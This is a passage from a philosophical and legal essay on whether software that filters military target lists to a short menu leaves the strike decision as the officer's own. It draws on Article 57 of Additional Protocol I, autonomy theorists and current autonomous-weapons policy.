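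Article 57 may also apply to the people who set the thresholds, even if they never plan a strike. Its first paragraph requires constant care to spare civilians in military operations generally, not just in individual attacks. That duty plausibly covers choosing how many targets to show an officer.

Article 57(2)(b) requires armed forces to cancel or suspend an attack they have already decided on if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The duty doesn't depend on having another target to strike, so an officer who discovers that his only target is a school has to stop even if that means failing his mission. Minab shows that the duty achieves little when nobody checks the target.

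When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it stated that this duty extends only to people who have the authority to cancel or suspend the attack and a practical possibility of doing so. This is sensible, since a clerk who cannot stop a missile should not be blamed for failing to. But on this reading, an officer whose army gives him a "reject" button and no practical way to use it may have neither a real choice nor the legal duty.

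The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel did neither, so the treaty does not bind them. The ICRC holds that both duties are also part of customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. The United States disagrees about Article 57(3). In 1991, responding to an ICRC memorandum about the Gulf War, the US Department of the Army said that the article's wording was not part of customary law and that the rule was not mandatory. It said that an attacker might follow the rule where possible, if he could still accomplish his mission at an acceptable risk, or might be unable to make the comparison.

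The American position on cancelling unlawful attacks is much closer to the Protocol's. In 1987, Michael Matheson, the State Department's deputy legal adviser, listed the principles in the Protocol that the United States supported. They included not attacking civilians and not carrying out attacks that would clearly cause disproportionate civilian casualties. An army that accepts those principles can hardly continue an attack once it knows the attack would violate them.

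So an American commander who knew about the radar and chose the launcher anyway might not have broken the rule in Article 57(3) in any form his government accepts as binding. But the United States does accept a duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, so he would still have to show that he took them, and choosing the radar looks like an obvious one.

Dorsey notes that people often treat errors in decision-support systems as unimportant because they assume human oversight will correct them. That assumption is weakest when the error is an omission, because an officer who checks both launchers against every rule will still not find the radar the system left out.

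A designer could deal with part of the problem by making the comparison in Article 57(3) before cutting the list to fit the screen. The program would check the targets it was about to drop and keep any with a similar military value and a lower expected death toll. In the example, this would have kept the radar on the list and made the list one line longer.

It would not recover a target that the classifier had rejected. If the army lowered the threshold to recover more radars, the software might list a farm lorry as a radar and present it as the option that endangered nobody. The commander would have to check it with a drone before treating it as the safer choice, and if he didn't have time for that, he would have only the two launchers to choose from.

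## How narrow is too narrow

A commander who has time to check only two launchers must strike one of them or strike nothing. Whether that leaves him too little for the decision to be his own depends on an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. A decision to strike is an officer's own only if he makes it from an adequate range of options.
2. Thinking carefully about the options he has does not make up for the ones he lacks.
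3. An officer with little time and no other source of information has hardly any options beyond choosing from the target menu or rejecting everything on it.
4. Filtering software can make a menu so narrow that these options are not an adequate range.
5. So an officer can deliberate well over a machine-made menu and have the final say, and the decision can still fail to be his own.

Defenders of endorsement theories reject premises 1 and 2. Raz was writing about whole lives, so his work gives premise 1 little support. That premise depends mainly on Hurka's idea that people determine what happens by ruling things out. Premise 3 is true only at some headquarters.

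Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* offers some support for premise 4. It warns that a system which controls "the amount and variety of choices presented" can steer people towards choices they might not have made independently, often without their noticing. It adds that losing control over which choices are offered means losing control over reasoning itself. That goes too far, since a commander's reasoning about three launchers can be entirely his own even if he has lost control over what he reasons about.

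The argument also works only if "adequate" means the same in premises 1 and 4. A low standard makes premise 1 easy to accept, because hardly anyone thinks a person with no options has decided anything, but few menus would fail that standard. A high standard rules out more menus, but it also implies that many ordinary decisions did not belong to the people who made them. The standard must therefore be one that some target menus fail and that every clear case of deciding for oneself passes.

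### The sentry on the bridge

In one clear case, a sentry stands alone at night on a narrow bridge, with his unit asleep behind him. A man with a knife runs at him and ignores a shouted warning. The sentry has nowhere to retreat to and no time to fetch anyone, so he can only fire or hold his fire. He sees the situation accurately, thinks for a second, and fires. He has only two options, one of them dreadful, but he still decides to shoot the attacker.

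The table applies five possible standards to the sentry and to the four menus compared earlier: thirty similar launchers (A); a radar, a fuel depot and a command post (B); the radar alone (C); and menu B with the power to ask for more intelligence or name another target (D). The commander's orders are to weaken the air defence before the helicopters fly at dawn. Striking any listed target would help, and the crews would probably die if the commander struck nothing, so no reasonable officer would reject the whole list.

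| What the officer must have | A | B | C | D | Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two options | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two eligible options of different kinds | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| An acceptable alternative to what he does | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No omission that would change what is permissible | Depends on what the software dropped | Depends on what the software dropped | Depends on what the software dropped | Depends on whether he can find it in time | Yes |
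| Power to reopen the menu and add to it | No | No | No | Yes, given time | No |

Requiring any two options is too weak a standard to be useful. Every menu with a reject button meets it, and so does the Man in the Pit, who can eat now or later. If an adequate range required only this, premise 4 would be false.

Requiring two eligible options of different kinds is closer to what Raz had in mind, and it rightly treats thirty launchers much like one. But the sentry fails this requirement, because holding his fire would let the attacker kill him and perhaps the people behind him. He would pass if an option counted as eligible whenever a strict pacifist could reasonably choose it. A pacifist could also reasonably reject the radar, though, so the commander with menu C would pass too, and the requirement would no longer rule out the menus it was meant to exclude.

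The requirement of an acceptable alternative comes from accounts of voluntary choice. Menu A meets it, because a commander who strikes one launcher had twenty-nine others that were just as acceptable, and the standard doesn't consider whether the options are nearly identical. The sentry's choice fails again, which is fair in a way. He might say afterwards that he had no choice, and most people would accept that as an excuse. But he would not mean that somebody else had decided to shoot, since a person can be forced into a decision and still be the one who makes it.

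The sentry also cannot reopen a menu, because he has no time and nobody to ask. This matters less in his case because he has no menu and can see the bridge for himself, whereas the commander sees the brigade only through his system. We could therefore apply this standard only when someone or something else has listed the options. The sentry would then no longer be a counterexample to it, though he would still be one to the standards that require eligible or acceptable alternatives.

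If two options are enough for the sentry, a single radar and a reject button might be enough for the commander, who also decides whether people live or die. A second sentry illustrates how the commander's case might differ. Suppose this sentry guards a similar bridge and has a console that lists his possible responses. The bridge has a steel gate that he could close in time by pressing a key, but the designers left the gate off the console to keep the list short, and nobody told him about the key. He considers firing and holding fire as carefully as the first sentry did, and fires.

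Both sentries chose between the same two courses of action, but the second killed a man whom he could have shut out. He didn't know that he could close the gate, so he never decided against it. His position was no narrower than the other sentry's, and it was wider if the gate counts as an option. So the number and variety of his options can't explain what was wrong with his position. The problem is that he could have done something he had no way of considering.

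### Being right and being in control

A rule against omitting options that would change what is permissible would rule out leaving off the gate. But this standard has little to do with how long or varied a menu is. Suppose that striking the radar on menu C would probably kill two farmers. The menu passes if the radar is the only target whose loss would save the helicopters, but it fails if the software left out a generator in an empty field whose loss would have saved them just as well.

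This looks like a standard for getting the right answer. A program that always found the safest target and fired without consulting anyone would leave out nothing important, but nobody would call its strikes an officer's own decisions. The standard closely resembles the comparison in Article 57(3), which protects civilians and does not cover who authored a strike.

Still, an omission can affect what a person has decided. The commander who strikes the radar believes he is accepting two deaths to save the crews. If he could have struck the generator instead, the two deaths were needless, and he never decided to kill anyone needlessly. Similarly, someone who signs a contract with a page missing has not agreed to what was on that page. The commander's problem is a lack of knowledge, so adding a fuel depot beside another farmhouse to his options would give him more variety without correcting his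 mistake.

The power to question or change the list is also largely separate from the range of options on it. An officer may have forty varied targets but no way to question the list, while another has only three launchers to choose from but a helpful analyst to ask about them. This power resembles independence, but it isn't quite what Raz meant by the word, because an officer given an honestly filtered list is neither coerced nor manipulated. A closer comparison is a committee whose chair decides what it may vote on. The members can vote as they like, but the chair has a great deal of control over the outcome, and a longer agenda doesn't necessarily reduce that control.

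A defender of the range condition could answer that asking for another target is itself an option, so an officer who can't ask has a narrower range. That is true, and it is why menu D scored higher than menu B. But the condition would then require one particular option, and the others would hardly matter. Raz's reasons for wanting variety in a life would do almost nothing to support such a condition.

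Reopening a menu also helps only if the officer has a source of information other than the system that produced it. Stanford FSI makes the same point about oversight in general, which it considers plausible when people have independent inputs and possibly illusory when they rely on the same inputs as the machine. An officer who searches the software's database for generators will not find one that the classifier never entered. He might find it in the original pictures, or by asking a patrol that drove past it. But he also needs a reason to look, and a list of three good targets doesn't give him one.

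### Whether there is a line at all

Perhaps no line separates too narrow from wide enough, and ranges of options are only better or worse. Wall comes close to this view in *Autonomy and Options*, where he treats autonomy as a matter of degree and asks which range would be best for a person. His approach handles the sentry well when applied to single decisions. The decision to fire can be the sentry's own, but less fully his than if he had a working gate and knew about it. Menu D is better than menu B, which is better than menu C. On this view, there is no particular target at which the commander stops being the author of the decision.

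Even Wall thinks some ranges of options are too poor, such as those of the Man in the Pit and of the women in Mill's example of polygamous marriage, but he offers no formula for identifying them.

An army has to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a display, and it can do so even if authorship is a matter of degree. A legislature can set a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour without believing that 51 differs in kind from 49. Likewise, an army could require at least two kinds of target, or an analyst whom the commander can call, as a sensible minimum without claiming that authorship disappears below it.

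But the argument was supposed to show that some decisions are not the officer's own. A scale of autonomy supports only the claim that they are less his own than they might have been. Anyone who wants the stronger conclusion has to explain why a particular list of options is the same kind of case as the pit rather than the bridge.

### Clouds, staff officers and software

A sentry might be unable to use his gate because its hinges have rusted, because a sergeant has locked it, or because the console doesn't list it. Robert Nozick thought such differences matter to whether a choice is voluntary. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he held that limits set by nature leave a choice voluntary, and that limits set by other people make it non-voluntary only if those people had no right to act as they did.

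Nozick imagines twenty-six men and twenty-six women who all want to marry and who agree about which partners are the most attractive. The most attractive man and woman marry each other, then the next two, and so on, until the last two can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick says the last two choose voluntarily, because the other fifty had every right to marry as they did.

By this reasoning, the sentry has no complaint if the sergeant had the authority to lock the gate. An army also has the right to decide which targets its officers may strike, so an authorised menu could never make a decision less than voluntary, even if it listed only one launcher. As with the family farmer, this may settle whether anyone has wronged the commander, but not whether he had enough options. Wall adds that people justly serving long prison sentences have forfeited their claim to many options but still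 lack an adequate range.

Wall also questions the common view that other people's interference narrows our options more than natural obstacles do. He suggests that in one respect a good-faith warning can restrict someone more than an unjust threat. We plausibly always have some reason to resist an unjust threat, which slightly offsets our reason to give in to it, but we have no reason to resist an honest warning about, for example, falling masonry. He concedes that unjust interference can spoil the options it leaves. But he thinks acting on one's own will is more fundamental than avoiding subjection to someone else's, and circumstances can also prevent people from acting on their own will.

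Suppose the enemy wants to keep a radar off a commander's list of targets. Its soldiers could throw a camouflage net over the radar, or its hackers could break into his software and delete the entry. Most people would say that the hackers had tampered with his decision and that the soldiers had merely hidden a radar, although both groups meant to influence what he did. If that difference is real, it concerns his independence, because his range of options is the same either way.

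Human superiors routinely narrow officers' options, and many armies have a doctrine about how to do it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army. A commander states the purpose of an operation, sets constraints and accepts a level of risk, then trusts subordinates to decide how to achieve the result. The Australian armed forces summarise this as "what not how".

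Under mission command, a subordinate knows what his superior has ruled out. If his orders forbid strikes west of the river, he can plan around the restriction or ask for an exception. Wall similarly argues that predictable legal restrictions do less damage because people can plan around them. A target menu can do the reverse of mission command by leaving an officer his broad purpose while settling much of how he will achieve it, and he may not know that anything has been ruled out.

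A staff officer can also drop a target without mentioning it, and he may later forget that he did. Software can keep a complete record of which targets it removed and at which step, so a commander might find it easier to trace a program's omissions than an officer's.

Using a machine can also make it harder to catch omissions by comparing lists. Two human staffs tend to overlook different things, so a commander who doubts his own staff's list can learn something by asking the brigade next door. But if both brigades use the same classifier and it scores generators too low, both lists will lack generators, and each commander may take the other's list as confirmation. An army could reduce this risk by sometimes having people draw up a list without the software.

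### The case for a short list

Gerald Dworkin gives the best-known philosophical case against simply adding options in "Is More Choice Always Better?", a chapter of *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988). He argues that choices have drawbacks. People have to spend time and effort learning about their options, and may worry about making the wrong decision. A new option also brings responsibility. Once parents can test for a genetic condition before a child is born, others may hold them responsible for not testing. People may also come under pressure to use an option they would have preferred not to have.

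All these drawbacks can arise with target menus. A longer list takes longer to check, and the officer may have to answer for a target he passed over. If the list includes a large command post near a village, a superior may press him to explain why he chose a generator instead.

But Dworkin is mostly concerned with the burden on the person choosing, who can reasonably decide that another option isn't worth the trouble. When an officer is spared the trouble of considering a safer target, the people who live near the more dangerous one may be harmed as a result. Deciding between targets is also his job, so he has less of a claim to be spared it than parents who would rather not know. Dworkin shows that more options aren't always better for the chooser, but it doesn't follow that someone else should remove options without telling the chooser.

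Lack of time is a stronger reason for a short list. Suppose that a strike on any target would cause somewhere between 0 and 12 expected civilian deaths, with every figure in between equally likely, and that one target's figure reveals nothing about another's. If the commander checks *n* targets and strikes the safest, the average toll is

12 / (*n* + 1).

The average is 6 deaths with one target, 4 with two, 3 with three, 2 with five, and 1 with eleven. If each check takes ten minutes, going from two targets to three takes ten minutes and saves one life on average. Going from five to eleven also saves one life on average, but takes an hour, which the helicopter crews may not have. So a list of three or five could well be better than a list of eleven.

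The formula assumes that the risks are unrelated. If all the launchers are parked in one village, checking a second and a third will hardly lower the average toll, which stays near 6. Time pressure therefore supports a short list only if its options are varied. The calculation is about saving lives, so it would be the same if a machine did the checking and the choosing.

An army also creates some of its own time pressure. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan observes that when commanders come to associate success with the speed and scale of targeting, there is less room for real deliberation. She asks whether the technology gradually narrows "the range of options considered acceptable". Unlike an officer under attack, a headquarters that promised its superiors a thousand targets by morning controls its deadline, so it can't treat that deadline as imposed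 by the enemy.

Finally, a filter may shorten a list by removing hospitals and schools, which the commander shouldn't want as targets anyway. But he sees only the short list, and can't tell whether the missing entries were hospitals or generators. One line under the list would help: "46 found; 4 protected sites removed; 9 below the confidence threshold; 30 ranked lower; 3 shown." He could read it in seconds without examining any of the 43 missing entries. If it also showed that seven of the nine below the threshold were possible generators, he would know what to ask the analyst about.

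### What the rules require

Official texts on human judgement and weapons deal mainly with whether, how much and at what stage a person takes part in the decision. They don't appear to set any minimum for the options that person can choose from.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023, requires that weapon systems let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that this phrase has no agreed definition, and that American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level changes with the circumstances. The article lists circumstances such as the time available, the operating environment and the ways a system might fail, but not the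 range of targets on offer.

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets "selected by an operator". In ordinary English, selecting suggests picking one thing from several. But the directive allows these weapons to find potential targets and point them out, as long as the operator controls which to engage. An operator who approves the only launcher on his screen presumably counts as having selected it. Just Security says it isn't clear where the directive would place AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders.

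The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, so that it adopts AI systems "that respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This wording protects an officer's authority to decide, which he keeps however short his list is. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), whose letter dates the order to 5 June, asked the Pentagon how it would reduce the risks of any revision that limits officers' ability to exercise human judgement over force.

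American targeting doctrine may be moving away from having people choose from lists of targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision approved in April 2026 that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions. An officer monitoring actions that software has started might only be able to stop them, with no list to choose from. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

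At the United Nations, a group of government experts has been drafting rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines. The group's draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (18 December 2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to ThePrint, this is meant for systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention. Software that only recommends targets to an officer therefore falls outside it.

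In the experts' discussions of the phrase, the group's chair asked which factors should determine the "amount and timing" of human judgement and control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. An officer could have plenty of both, with an hour to think before every strike, and still have only one launcher to consider.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objects that the draft no longer requires the effects of these weapons to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". Restoring that requirement would be worthwhile, but it would not address missing options, because a program that never lists generators is entirely predictable in that respect and may be able to explain each launcher it does list.

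On 21 November 2026, states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC regretted this omission in a statement that day and said that "the imperative to act remains". The ICRC urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Its May 2021 position had set out the restrictions, including human supervision and limits on the types of target and on how long and over what area a weapon operates. These recommendations narrow what a machine may strike but don't require a wider choice for the person supervising it.

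States could write separate rules for decision-support systems. Blanchard and Bruun set out three options: bring these systems into the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a new process, or take no special approach. They recommend that states consider whether a dedicated process is needed, while recognising the trade-offs.

Marijan has already proposed parts of a useful rule. She wants commanders to have the training, time and authority to evaluate recommendations critically, which would make the power to reopen a menu more than a formality. She also wants armies to keep records of decisions throughout a system's life that outsiders can review. If those records included what each filter had removed and who had set it to do so, an investigator could find out whether a commander who struck a launcher beside a farmhouse had the chance to strike something else.
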